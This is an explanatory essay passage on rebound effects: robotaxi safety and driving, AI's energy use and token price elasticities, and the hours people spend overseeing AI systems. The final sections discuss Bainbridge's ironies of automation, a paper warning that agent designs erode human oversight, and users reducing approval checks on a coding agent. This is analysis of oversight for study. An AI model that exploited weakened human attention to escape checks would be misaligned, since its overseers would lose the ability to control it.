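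Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* reports that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and a slightly higher crash rate in Austin, where the sample was small. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent overall. Newer figures from Waymo itself, through June 2026, show 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

These are rates per mile, and a robotaxi drives more miles per trip than a private car. If 100 miles in private cars become 187 miles in robotaxis, a 68% lower crash rate means about 40% fewer crashes. With the 35% lower rate from San Francisco, the same replacement would produce about 21% more crashes, though many would be minor. With 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, injury crashes would still fall by nearly two-thirds. Robotaxis could also raise the number of crashes by replacing bus rides, because that adds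 cars to the road without removing any.

The result also depends on which human drivers Waymo's cars are compared with. Hunter College and Open Plans used New York's professional drivers, whom they found to be far safer than the city's average driver. Waymo's cars had about 67% fewer injury crashes per mile, but one and a half times as many crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. The two groups drove in different places, however, and New York's slow traffic may make its crashes less severe. The researchers say the robotaxis have driven too few miles for a firm conclusion.

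### Which forecasts were right

Robotaxis are still too rare to have had a visible effect on total driving. One in twenty American adults had taken a driverless ride by February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026). Even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo opened to the public in November 2024, LAist's *Waymos are everywhere in much of LA* reports that about 5% of residents had used a driverless car in the past year, compared with 28% who had used ride-hailing and 91% who had traveled in a private vehicle. The traffic engineer Schwartz told Streetsblog NYC that Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles in six years, a thousandth of a percent of the distance Americans drove.

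| Quantity | Early forecast | Evidence so far | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes per mile | Decrease | 68% fewer for Waymo | Right in sign |
| Empty driving | Increase, about 11% in Fagnant and Kockelman's main run | 87% on top of miles with passengers | Right in sign, much too small |
| Traffic after pooled ride-hailing | Decrease | Ride-hailing raised driving by about 5% in San Francisco | Wrong in sign |
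| Pooling in robotaxis | Less driving if riders share | Little sharing | Not yet testable |
| Total driving | Increase | Fleets too small to measure | Not yet testable |
| Energy use | From a large decrease to more than double | Electric fleets, no estimate of the total effect | Not yet testable |
| Date of arrival | Nearly all vehicles automated by 2050 | 5% of American adults have had a ride | Not yet testable |

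Low use of shared rides makes the lower traffic estimates in the robotaxi pooling forecasts less relevant, but it does not refute the forecasts, which were conditional on people sharing rides. Waymo's trips in California carried an average of 1.4 passengers, including friends and families traveling together. In Austin and Atlanta, people who ask Uber for a shared ride cannot get a Waymo, according to Uber's *Riders in Austin and Atlanta can now access Waymo autonomous rides* (2026).

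Automation's effect on energy use is hard to judge because all the major American robotaxi fleets are electric, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter*. If a robotaxi drives 1.87 miles for each mile with a passenger, it must use at least 46% less energy per mile than the private car it replaces to avoid increasing energy use. An electric robotaxi may well do that when it replaces a gasoline car, but the saving would come from the electric motor, and the rider could have bought an electric car without automation. The electric fleets are consistent with Wadud and colleagues' view that automation would ease the switch to cleaner fuels, but they don't show how many of the cars would have been electric anyway.

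An arrival date can be early or late, but it is not a prediction of an increase or a decrease. Wadud and colleagues also assumed their 2050 date rather than predicting it.

Reviews of the models still show an increase in total driving but differ on its size. *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag* (Lopez, 2026) reports that Naz and Mattingly combined earlier studies and found an average increase of 5.95%, with 5.3% for shared cars and 6.9% for others. An earlier review from the Technical University of Vienna estimated that widespread private ownership would increase driving by 15 to 59%, according to Mobility Lab.

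Most of the models covered privately owned driverless cars, but very few of these are on the road. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (June 2026) describes robotaxis as spreading within fixed service areas and forecasts that ordinary privately owned cars will remain common for some time.

Robotaxis are a poor test of these forecasts. The largest increase in Wadud and colleagues' model came from freeing the driver's time, but someone who switches from an Uber to a Waymo was already a passenger. Robotaxi passengers also pay for each trip, and the company has a reason to avoid empty miles. The owner of a driverless car could save money by sending it home empty instead of paying to park, as some households in the Sacramento experiment did with their chauffeurs.

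## Whether AI raises or lowers energy use

A forecast about "AI's energy use" can refer to the electricity that data centers (the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models) draw, the energy that one AI task takes, or the energy used by the offices, factories and freight companies that adopt AI. One of these can fall while the others rise. Most of the public argument about AI and energy concerns data centers.

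### The latest figures

Data centers worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. The IEA expects them to use about 950 in 2030, or around 3% of global electricity demand, and expects consumption in AI-focused data centers to triple.

*Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), a set of scenarios from the electricity research institute EPRI, estimates that data centers use 4 to 5% of US electricity and will use 9 to 17% by 2030. Data centers accounted for about half of the growth in US electricity use in 2025, according to figures in the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. The American Public Power Association notes that US consumption had been nearly flat for 15 years before this growth. The EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, estimates that servers used 7% of commercial-sector electricity in 2025 and projects that they will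 use 22 to 33% by 2050.

Energy per task is falling by at least a factor of ten each year, as described in the first section. The IEA estimates that if simple AI text queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centers use now. Simple questions to chatbots therefore cannot explain much of data centers' energy use.

Nobody directly measures how much AI changes energy use in the sectors that adopt it. He et al. estimate that American commercial buildings, manufacturing and commercial transport use 35.9 quads a year, compared with 0.6 quads for the country's data centers in 2023. A change of less than 2% in those sectors' energy use would equal all of that data-center consumption.

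### How the pattern changed twice

In 1999 Huber and Mills predicted in Forbes that half of the American electric grid would power the digital economy within a decade. Koomey, an energy researcher, later estimated that data centers used about 2% of the country's electricity in 2010. Adding the computers in homes and offices would raise that figure, but not to anywhere near half. Data centers' electricity use did double worldwide between 2000 and 2005, so Huber and Mills were right that computing would use more electricity, but they greatly overestimated the increase.

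Growth in data centers' electricity use then almost stopped. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) estimated that the world's data centers handled 550% more computing work in 2018 than in 2010 but used only 6% more electricity. Energy per unit of work had fallen by about 84%. Under the break-even rule, a 513% increase in work would have canceled that saving exactly. Total use stayed nearly flat because the actual increase happened to be close to that.

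A forecaster who assumed that balance would continue would soon have been wrong. American data centers used about 76 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2018 and 176 in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

Some of the energy savings of the 2010s could happen only once. Companies moved their computing from small, wasteful server rooms to large data centers, ran several jobs on each machine, and cut the electricity used for cooling. A data center that uses as much electricity for cooling and other overhead as for computing can reduce its total use by 45% if it cuts the overhead to a tenth of the computing load. Eliminating the remaining overhead would then reduce the new total by only 9%.

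Meanwhile, companies began installing more servers again, and more of them contained the high-power chips that AI runs on. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, according to the IEA. Efficiency per task kept improving, but not fast enough to offset the growth in computing and the shift to more energy-intensive types.

Chatbots can't account for most of the early rise in data centers' energy use. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, worldwide use had doubled since 2017, partly because of cloud computing, streaming and cryptocurrency mining.

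### The argument that efficiency will backfire

*From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) argues against the idea that efficiency will eventually shrink AI's footprint. It disputes a prediction by Patterson and colleagues that the carbon footprint of training AI models will "plateau, then shrink", and calls the opposite outcome highly plausible.

Their argument begins with efficiency itself, which nobody disputes. Chips do more work per unit of energy, and data centers waste less on cooling.

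They then assume that efficiency makes AI cheaper. It generally does if companies pass the saving on to customers, although the price may fall by much less than the electricity used per task.

Cheaper AI leads people to use more of it. As evidence, Luccioni and colleagues note that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, shipped 3.7 million of them in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though each generation of chips was more efficient than the last. But the models also became more capable, so companies may have bought more chips because AI could do new things rather than because it cost less.

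Finally, the extra use has to outweigh the saving, and the evidence for this is the weakest. Luccioni and colleagues observe that data centers' energy use keeps rising as their efficiency improves, but as with Google's electricity bill, that could happen even if efficiency had greatly slowed the rise. They also cite roads that became more congested after being widened. Duranton and Turner's data suggest that wider roads do bring more driving, but it is doubtful that they bring more congestion.

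Other effects in their account occur outside data centers. Apple's AI features ran only on its newest iPhones, so people who wanted them had to buy a new phone, which takes energy to make. AI also selects advertisements that persuade people to buy more things. But some indirect effects lower emissions. Google estimated that the routes its Maps service suggests reduce emissions by an average of 3.4%, and technology companies' contracts to buy clean power help pay for new wind and solar farms.

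Luccioni and colleagues also answer the objection that similar warnings have been wrong before. Koomey and Masanet blamed the failed predictions of the dot-com years on poor data and on forecasters overlooking gains in data-center efficiency. Luccioni and colleagues agree that the data are poor but reply that AI need not repeat the pattern. The sharp rise in energy consumption after 2018 supports them, since efficiency gains had kept consumption nearly flat for a long period before it.

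### Estimates of how use responds to price

Testing whether cheaper AI increases use enough to raise total energy use requires an estimate of elasticity, which measures how strongly use responds to price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates it using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from many AI companies.

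Demirer and colleagues studied how price affects use of open models, which anyone may run, so several companies sell access to the same model at different prices. They used 32,539 daily observations to see how many tokens each company sold as its price changed. Comparing prices and use across different models would be misleading, because better models cost more and attract more users.

| What the comparison controls for | Elasticity |
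| --- | --- |
| The date | 0.55 |
| The date and the model | 1.08 |
| The model on each date, and each company's version of it | 1.11 |

All three estimates also control for speed and for how much text the model can take in at once. The last estimate has a standard error of 0.22, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.7 to 1.5. OpenRouter automatically chooses the seller for many customers, partly by price, so some of the response comes from its software.

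Demirer and colleagues see limited scope for a Jevons effect in the short run, although their elasticity estimate is just above 1. They reason that the estimate includes customers who switch between sellers of the same model, so the elasticity for the whole market must be smaller.

A hypothetical example shows how much switching can matter. Two companies each sell 100 tokens a day at the same price. One cuts its price by 10% and sells 11 more tokens, nine of which its rival would otherwise have sold. The price-cutting company's sales have an elasticity of about 1.1. But total sales rise by only 1%, while the average price falls by about 5%, so the market's elasticity is about 0.2.

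Lisk (2026), who also used OpenRouter data, had to assume how many potential customers were not buying at all. Changing that assumption moved the average elasticity from about 0.78 to 1.10, so the assumption alone determined whether the estimate was above or below 1.

Demirer and colleagues limit their conclusion to the short run. A firm may need months to redesign its work around AI, so estimates based on day-to-day price changes can miss most of the effect of a lasting price cut. They think this delay is consistent with the huge growth in token use over several years.

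The conclusion about the Jevons paradox is also less prominent in the version that Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026. Its abstract, reproduced in Taylor (2026), covers supply, falling prices, turnover among models and differences between them, but not elasticities or the paradox. This omission is a reason to keep treating the estimate as preliminary, though it is not evidence that the estimate was wrong.

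### What happened when GPT-5.6 became cheaper

Price cuts in the summer of 2026 gave a more dramatic test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 comes in three versions, Luna (the cheapest), Terra, and Sol (the most powerful). On July 30 OpenAI cut Luna's price by roughly 80% and Terra's by 20% but left Sol's unchanged, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). OpenRouter's customers also got 50% off Luna and Terra from July 27 to August 14. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares their use with that in the preceding weeks. The last two rows below are calculated from its figures and the discounts that applied from July 30.

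| | Terra | Luna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total discount | 60% | 90% |
| Tokens per day | 5.6 times as many | 13.8 times as many |
| Spending | 2.2 times as much | 1.4 times as much |
| Implied elasticity | 1.9 | 1.1 |

Use of Sol rose only 11%, so a general surge in demand for OpenAI's models probably doesn't explain the jump. But all three versions had come out on July 9, and developers may still have been finding that the two cheaper ones were good enough for their work.

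Usage after the discount is another reason to distrust these elasticities. When OpenRouter's 50% discount on Luna and Terra ended, their prices doubled, but customers used 38% more of them per day than during the discount. Developers who had tried the models were probably putting them into products, and some of the growth during the discount may have had the same cause. The figures after the discount cover only six days.

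Most of the increase could also come from users switching from other models. Luna and Terra went from 0.7% to 7.8% of OpenRouter's tokens, and about three-quarters of that gain came from other companies' share. But rivals can lose share while selling more tokens if the total grows. OpenRouter reports that use of models from outside OpenAI rose gently.

OpenAI's share of tokens rose from 7.1% to 12.4% while its token volume nearly doubled, which implies that total use of OpenRouter grew by roughly a tenth. For every 1,000 tokens customers had used before, they now used about 1,100. Within those totals, use of Luna and Terra rose from 7 tokens to 86, and use of all other models rose from 993 to 1,014. If use of the other models would have grown by 2% without the discount, all 79 extra Luna and Terra tokens were new use. If it would have grown by 10%, nearly all 79 replaced other models' tokens.

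Even the new use on OpenRouter may have moved there from other services. A developer who had been buying GPT-5.6 directly from OpenAI could save half by switching to OpenRouter. The episode shows that developers respond strongly to price when choosing a model, but it doesn't show how much AI they use in total.

### Why an elasticity of one is not the threshold

Demirer and colleagues define the Jevons paradox as a rise in total spending on AI when AI gets cheaper, which requires a price elasticity of demand above 1. The same threshold applies to energy use only if AI's price and its energy use per unit fall by the same proportion.

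Suppose the price of a unit of AI work falls to 1/a of what it was, and the energy it takes falls to 1/b. If the elasticity is e, people use aᵉ times as much. Total energy use is therefore multiplied by

aᵉ / b

and it rises when

e > ln b / ln a

If the price falls tenfold (a = 10), energy per unit falls fourfold (b = 4), and the elasticity is 0.8, people use 6.3 times as much AI. Energy use rises by 58%, although total spending falls by 37%. If the elasticity is 0.5 instead, people use 3.2 times as much and energy use falls by 21%. With these values of a and b, energy use rises when the elasticity is above about 0.6.

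| Fall in price | Fall in energy per unit | Elasticity above which energy use rises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | 4-fold | 0.6 |
| 10-fold | None | 0 |
| 4-fold | 10-fold | 1.7 |

So backfire is possible with an elasticity below 1 and not certain with one above 1. If a company lowers its price by accepting a smaller profit, each token takes as much energy as before, so any extra use raises total energy use. Axios reports that cheap Chinese models had put pressure on OpenAI's prices. OpenAI attributes a 20% reduction in the cost of serving its models to better low-level software, much less than the 80% cut in Luna's price. If the energy per Luna token also fell by 20%, backfire would occur at any elasticity above about 0.14.

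Over longer periods the gap may be smaller. Demirer and colleagues report that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. If energy per task fell tenfold a year, it fell a hundredfold over those two years, and the threshold would be about 0.67. The IEA gives tenfold as a minimum, so the threshold could be higher.

News about AI spending doesn't reliably show whether energy use is rising or falling, because token prices change too. Rogelberg (2026) reported in June that companies were spending more on AI even as tokens got cheaper. By September, Fortune (2026) was quoting Khazarian, chief economist at the payments company Ramp, who saw a "crack in the AI thesis" because cheaper tokens were not sharply increasing demand for the best models. But if prices fall by 40% and spending falls by 20%, people are buying a third more tokens, and energy use rises unless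 each token takes at least 25% less energy.

Spending can also grow much faster than energy use. Major AI companies' revenue grew fivefold in a year, according to the IEA, while electricity use in AI-focused data centers grew by 50% in 2025.

The formula assumes that people want the same product before and after the price change. But during 2025, developers on OpenRouter moved to better models while paying a fairly stable average price per token. Those models may use more energy per token, and people may use them more because they are better. The formula also leaves out the energy used to train a model, which does not depend on how many people later use it. This omission matters less than it once did. *The IEA Weighs in* quotes the IEA's finding that AI's energy use had "shifted decisively from training to inference", which means running finished models.

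A shortage of chips or power can also override the response to price. If customers are waiting for computing capacity, a data center will run at full power even if its software becomes more efficient, and will serve more requests with the same electricity. Total electricity use then depends on how fast companies can build new capacity. The IEA reports that shortages of chips, turbines and transformers are already slowing construction, so for the next few years forecasts based on construction may be better than those based on elasticities.

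### Energy use in the sectors that adopt AI

He and colleagues estimated how AI would affect energy use outside data centers. They matched American occupations with the sectors where people do that work, then used ratings of which tasks AI could speed up to calculate how much of each sector's energy use AI might affect, for a total of 12.1 quads.

Next they assumed savings of 10 to 55% where AI does a task outright and 3 to 15% where it helps a worker. The second range is low because an office still needs heat and light even if its staff finish their work sooner. They also assumed a range for how much activity would grow, then ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing values at random from these ranges.

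The savings and growth figures below are calculated from the averages of the published ranges. The net changes are the published medians, in quads a year at full adoption.

| | Commercial buildings | Industry | Transport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy AI could affect | 4.2 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Saving per unit | 15% | 17% | 21% |
| Growth in activity | 12% | 55% | 69% |
| Growth that cancels the saving | 18% | 21% | 26% |
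| Net change | −0.22 | +1.25 | +1.12 |
| Range for 90% of runs | −0.50 to +0.08 | +0.49 to +2.19 | +0.40 to +2.02 |
| Runs with the same sign | 88% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

He and colleagues warn that the last row shows how robust the signs are within the assumed ranges, not how probable they are in reality. The signs depend mostly on those ranges. The model calculates each sector's growth in activity by multiplying a basic response by a number representing how strongly demand in that sector reacts. Energy use rises if this multiplier is above roughly 0.8. He and colleagues assumed 0.3 to 0.7 for commercial buildings and 1.5 to 2.5 for industry and transport, so each range lies entirely on one side of the threshold.

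Swapping the middle values of the two sectors' multipliers reverses the sign of both results. With the buildings multiplier, transport activity would grow by only 17%, and the energy use AI affects there would fall by about 7%. With the transport multiplier, energy use in the affected part of commercial buildings would rise by about 25%.

There are reasons for the assumed difference, since an office that is already comfortable doesn't need more heating, while a factory with lower costs can sell more goods. But He and colleagues took their values from research on other technologies. For transport, they relied partly on Wadud and colleagues' forecast for self-driving cars and on a study of Uber and Lyft, although their model's transport sector covers freight and commercial vehicles and excludes private cars.

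Some of the borrowed numbers also measure something other than what they are used for. Saunders estimated a 55% rebound for manufacturing, but He and colleagues use 55% as the most likely growth in activity where AI does a task outright. When each unit uses 21% less energy, a 55% rebound requires activity to grow by only about 14%.

They acknowledge the difference and report that converting the numbers halves the total increase, from 2.16 quads to 1.08, without changing whether energy use rises or falls in any sector. That result depends on where in the model the numbers are converted. If one reads the table's growth figures as rebound instead, energy use falls in all three sectors, because every figure is below 100%.

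The total also depends on which sectors adopt AI first. So far, most adoption is in commercial buildings, where people use AI for work associated with 1.14 quads of energy, compared with 0.19 in industry and 0.06 in transport. Applying the model's results per quad to these amounts gives a saving of about 0.06 quads in buildings and increases of 0.05 in industry and 0.02 in transport, for a net effect of almost zero. Uneven adoption across sectors can therefore change the sign of the total, even though partial adoption cannot change the sign within a sector.

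### Estimates of the energy AI could save

The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption, if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them. That is nearly four times the electricity it expects data centers to use in 2030. In an earlier report, the IEA concluded that AI could prevent far more emissions in the energy sector than data centers cause, but warned of rebound effects such as people switching from public transport to self-driving cars.

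For freight, the IEA estimates a decrease in energy use, but He and colleagues estimate an increase. Self-driving trucks use 10 to 20% less fuel, and AI could reduce the energy use of road freight by about 4% by 2035, according to Altiorem's *Energy and AI*, a summary of the IEA's 2025 report. The IEA's figure is an estimate of potential savings, whereas He and colleagues allow for growth in freight activity.

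The price-versus-energy threshold helps explain how both could be reasonable. Suppose a self-driving truck uses 15% less fuel, and doing without a driver lowers the price of freight by 30%. Energy use rises if the elasticity of demand for freight is above about 0.46. If companies paid a remote operator for every truck and the price fell by only 10%, the threshold would be about 1.5. AI often saves more labor than energy, so backfire is easier in the sectors that adopt it than with an ordinary fuel-saving engine.

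AI could also raise energy use by making the whole economy grow. The IEA estimates this would add 1 to 4% to global energy demand in 2035. Energy demand would grow less than the economy because most of the growth would be in services and rich countries, where extra output takes relatively little energy.

After combining this growth with the 3% saving, energy use could fall by as much as about 2% or rise by as much as about 1%, before adding the data centers' own electricity. The comparison is rough because the two percentages use slightly different measures of energy. The 2% fall is the least likely of these outcomes because it combines the full savings, which require companies to adopt AI widely, with the smallest boost to growth, which assumes that they don't.

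## Whether AI raises or lowers the work of human oversight

Human hours can rebound just as energy use can. If each AI system needs less supervision, companies may run more systems. The oversight workload is the time people spend supervising AI systems while they operate or reviewing the decisions they make about cases. It depends on three numbers:

oversight hours = systems or decisions × share that needs a human × time per check

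Suppose a bank's AI decides 10,000 loan applications a month, staff review 20% of the decisions, and each review takes six minutes. Reviewing takes staff 200 hours a month. If a better model lets the bank review only 5%, the workload falls to 50 hours, and it would return to 200 hours only if applications quadrupled.

Nobody at the bank spent time overseeing AI before the bank had any, so adopting AI always raises oversight work from zero. A forecaster therefore has to say what oversight hours are being compared with. They can be far lower than the hours loan officers used to spend on applications and still grow every year as the bank uses more AI.

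### Hours needed, hours required and hours spent

"Oversight hours" can mean the hours needed for safe operation, the hours required by rules, or the hours people actually spend. These can move in opposite directions. Suppose a law requires a bank to review every loan application its AI rejects, and a proper review takes ten minutes.

| | First year | Second year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals | 1,000 | 2,000 |
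| Refusals that need a person's judgment | 50 | 40 |
| Time staff spend on each refusal | 30 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Hours needed | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| Hours required | 167 | 333 |
| Hours spent | 8.3 | 11.1 |

The better model makes fewer doubtful refusals, so the hours needed for safe operation fall by a fifth. But the hours required double, and the hours spent rise by a third. In the first year, staff spend exactly the hours needed for safe operation, but they spread them over all 1,000 refusals and review none of them properly. The figure for hours needed also assumes that someone can tell which 50 refusals are doubtful. If nobody can, safe operation may need a proper review of all 1,000.

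### How the price of AI affects human hours

Economists have a rule for predicting whether cheaper machines raise or lower demand for the people who work beside them. Alfred Marshall worked out the reasoning in the 1890s, and John Hicks put it into algebra in 1932. In the simplest version, firms make a product from two inputs, here AI and human time, and doubling both inputs doubles the output (constant returns to scale).

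Let s be AI's share of costs, σ the ease of substituting one input for the other, and e the price elasticity of demand for the product (ignoring the minus sign). When AI gets 1% cheaper, two things happen:

- The product gets s% cheaper, so customers buy s × e percent more of it.
- Firms use more AI and less human time for each unit, so hours per unit fall by s × σ percent.

The elasticity of human hours with respect to AI's price is therefore

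s × (σ − e)

Cheaper AI raises human hours only if customers' response to the lower price (e) is stronger than firms' tendency to replace people with AI (σ). The cost share affects the size of the change but not its direction.

The table shows a 10% fall in the price of AI when s is 0.3 and σ is 0.5.

| | e = 1.2 | e = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of the product | −3% | −3% |
| Amount sold | +3.6% | +0.9% |
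| Human hours per unit | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Total human hours | +2.1% | −0.6% |

Several of the rule's assumptions fail for oversight. It assumes firms freely choose how much human time to use, but a law or company policy may fix the amount. If every unit needs the same human time, σ is zero, and any growth in sales raises hours. The rule also assumes that AI gets cheaper but not better. A more reliable model needs less checking even at the same price, and the formula leaves out this reduction in hours.

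It also assumes that firms can hire as many people as they want at the going wage. A hospital that cannot find another radiologist cannot respond to cheaper AI by using more radiologist time. And the formula holds only for small changes, whereas AI prices can fall by 80% in a day, as the price of one OpenAI model did in July 2026.

A more basic problem is that the rule can at best predict how many hours of oversight firms choose to buy, which may be fewer than safe operation needs. Firms buy most inputs because customers want what those inputs produce, but they buy oversight partly to prevent harm, and some of that harm may fall on other people. A taxi company that cuts supervision saves the full wage but may not pay the full cost of the resulting accidents.

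### Textiles, steel and cars

The longest record of how human work responds to automation comes from manufacturing. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) examined two centuries of data on the American textile, steel and car industries and found that employment grew along with productivity for a century or more, then fell while productivity kept rising.

Bessen argues that demand was at first very elastic and later became satiated, as demand for heating or light can. In the simplest case, where labor is the only cost, a 1% rise in productivity cuts both the price and the labor per unit by 1%. Employment then changes by (e − 1) percent, where e is the price elasticity of demand. When few people could afford much cloth, lower prices increased sales enough to raise employment. Once people had all the cloth they wanted, further improvements mostly removed jobs.

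American broad-fabric mills employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports explain part of this drop, but Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

This history is limited evidence about oversight, because Bessen counted all production workers, not just those who watched machines. Making cloth in 1900 also required weavers, while an AI system can often work with nobody watching.

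### Bainbridge on monitoring

Automation also creates new work. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating industrial processes may expand the problems with human operators rather than eliminate them. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the system and take over when something abnormal happens.

People are bad at monitoring an automated plant and taking over when it fails. They can't stay alert for long when almost nothing happens, and they lose the skill to run the plant by hand if they seldom do it. So operators have to handle the hardest situations with little practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

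Greater reliability therefore doesn't lower all three numbers together in the formula for oversight hours. Fewer incidents need a person, but each may take longer because it is harder and the person is out of practice. Training adds hours that the formula leaves out, and those hours don't fall when incidents become rarer.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by running code, sending messages or using other software. It argues that current ways of building agents damage people's ability to oversee them. It also warns of a feedback loop in which developers train agents on the approvals of people who have stopped paying attention.

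### Breast screening with a fixed number of scans

In MASAI, a Swedish trial, AI reduced the number of times radiologists read breast scans. Sweden normally has two radiologists read each scan. The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to this standard method or to screening in which AI sent some scans to one radiologist and others to two (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

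Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% in the trial's interim results from 2023, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. If workload means the number of readings, radiologists read the average scan about 1.1 times instead of twice.

To check whether radiologists missed more cancers when AI reduced the number of readings, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

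ecancer describes this as a 12% reduction caused by AI. That claim is too strong, because the rates correspond to about 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other, and a difference of 11 could easily be chance. But Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was acceptably close to the standard method, and it passed. The hours that safe screening needs probably did fall, along with the hours spent.

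The direction of the change in human reading hours was easy to predict. Sweden invites eligible women to breast screening every one and a half to two years, so the number of scans depends on women's ages and the screening schedule, and the cost of reading scans has no immediate effect on it. In the Hicks–Marshall rule, this means that e, the elasticity of demand for scans, is close to zero, so hours fall if AI can replace any human reading.

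A 44% saving in radiologists' reading disappears if the number of scans grows by 79%. A health service could exceed that growth by using the saving to screen women every year instead of every two years. This would double the number of scans, and radiologists would do 12% more reading than before AI. Total reading time would also return to its old level if each remaining reading took 79% longer, but nothing suggests so large an increase.

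The trial's reduction in workload is also close to the largest its design allows. As long as one radiologist reads every scan, AI can remove at most half of the readings. A much better AI would barely reduce the workload further unless the health service also let some scans go unread by any person.

### Remote staff for robotaxis

Waymo's robotaxis can ask a person for advice, for example about how to get around an obstacle. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty at any time as of February 17, 2026. They served a fleet of 3,000 cars that gave more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about one person for every 43 cars, or less than two minutes of staff time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests.

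If each car would otherwise have had a driver, the company could run 43 times as many cars before its remote staff outnumbered the drivers they replaced. (The true figure is somewhat lower, since some of the 3,000 cars are always charging or parked.)

Such a small staff can serve so many cars because the cars don't wait for help in an emergency. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward J. Markey that if nobody answers a truck's request, the truck makes a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. If unanswered requests caused crashes, Aurora would need someone ready for every truck.

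Besides remote assistants, robotaxi companies employ people to clean and repair cars, help customers and rescue stuck vehicles. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston modeled these jobs and estimated that robotaxis would need 57% to 76% fewer frontline workers than traditional taxis. By the break-even rule, rides would have to grow by 133% to 317% to restore the lost jobs.

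Lower fares could cause some of that growth. If robotaxis eventually cut fares by 40%, restoring the jobs would take a demand elasticity of about 1.7 with the smaller saving and 2.8 with the larger. An elasticity of 1.7 is possible, but fares have not fallen yet. Salvador cites the IEA's finding that robotaxi rides still cost more than ordinary ride-hailing in the United States and China. For now, a forecast that robotaxis reduce frontline work per ride is much safer than a forecast about total frontline work.

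The number of remote staff could still rise. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, puts the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 cars in October. If it grows fivefold, staff time per car must fall by 80% to keep total hours constant. In its letter to Markey, Waymo states that requests to remote staff don't grow one-for-one with miles and that better software has materially reduced the rate of requests. The cars also resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers.

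Outsiders can't check whether the rate is falling fast enough. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies Markey asked refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. If Waymo again publishes the number of staff on duty, outsiders could use that instead. A count above 70 would show that staff hours had risen, but not whether the extra staff were needed.

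Companies also have to hire for the busiest moments. Suppose requests keep 50 people busy on average and arrive independently of each other. A common rule of thumb for keeping waits short is to add twice the square root of that number, or about 14 people, for a total of 64. With five times as many cars and the same software, the company would need 250 people plus about 32, for a total of 282, or 4.4 times as many. Large fleets need somewhat fewer staff per car, but this advantage disappears when a storm or power cut makes hundreds of cars ask for help at once.

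Axios reports that remote staff can get bored when things are quiet and overwhelmed in an emergency. Zoox, another robotaxi company, wrote in its letter to Markey that it will take robotaxis out of service if its remote staff are too busy. The number of supervisors can then limit the number of cars in service, and the hours of oversight depend on how many people the company has hired.

### How people supervise AI agents

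People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience with them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asked users to approve each action. Users could turn off these requests and could interrupt the agent at any time.

| | New users | Experienced users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approval | about 20% | over 40% |
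| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

A turn is one stretch of work between the user's instructions. Anthropic interprets the two changes as a shift in how users supervise the agent, from checking each step in advance as beginners to letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong as they gain experience.

Experienced users could spend more or less total time on supervision than beginners. Suppose 100 sessions have ten turns each, each session with approvals has 50 requests, and each request takes five seconds. Experienced users would handle 1,000 fewer requests than beginners, saving 83 minutes, but would interrupt 40 more times. If each interruption took more than about two minutes, they would spend more time supervising overall. Anthropic did not measure how long interruptions take or how long people watch without intervening.

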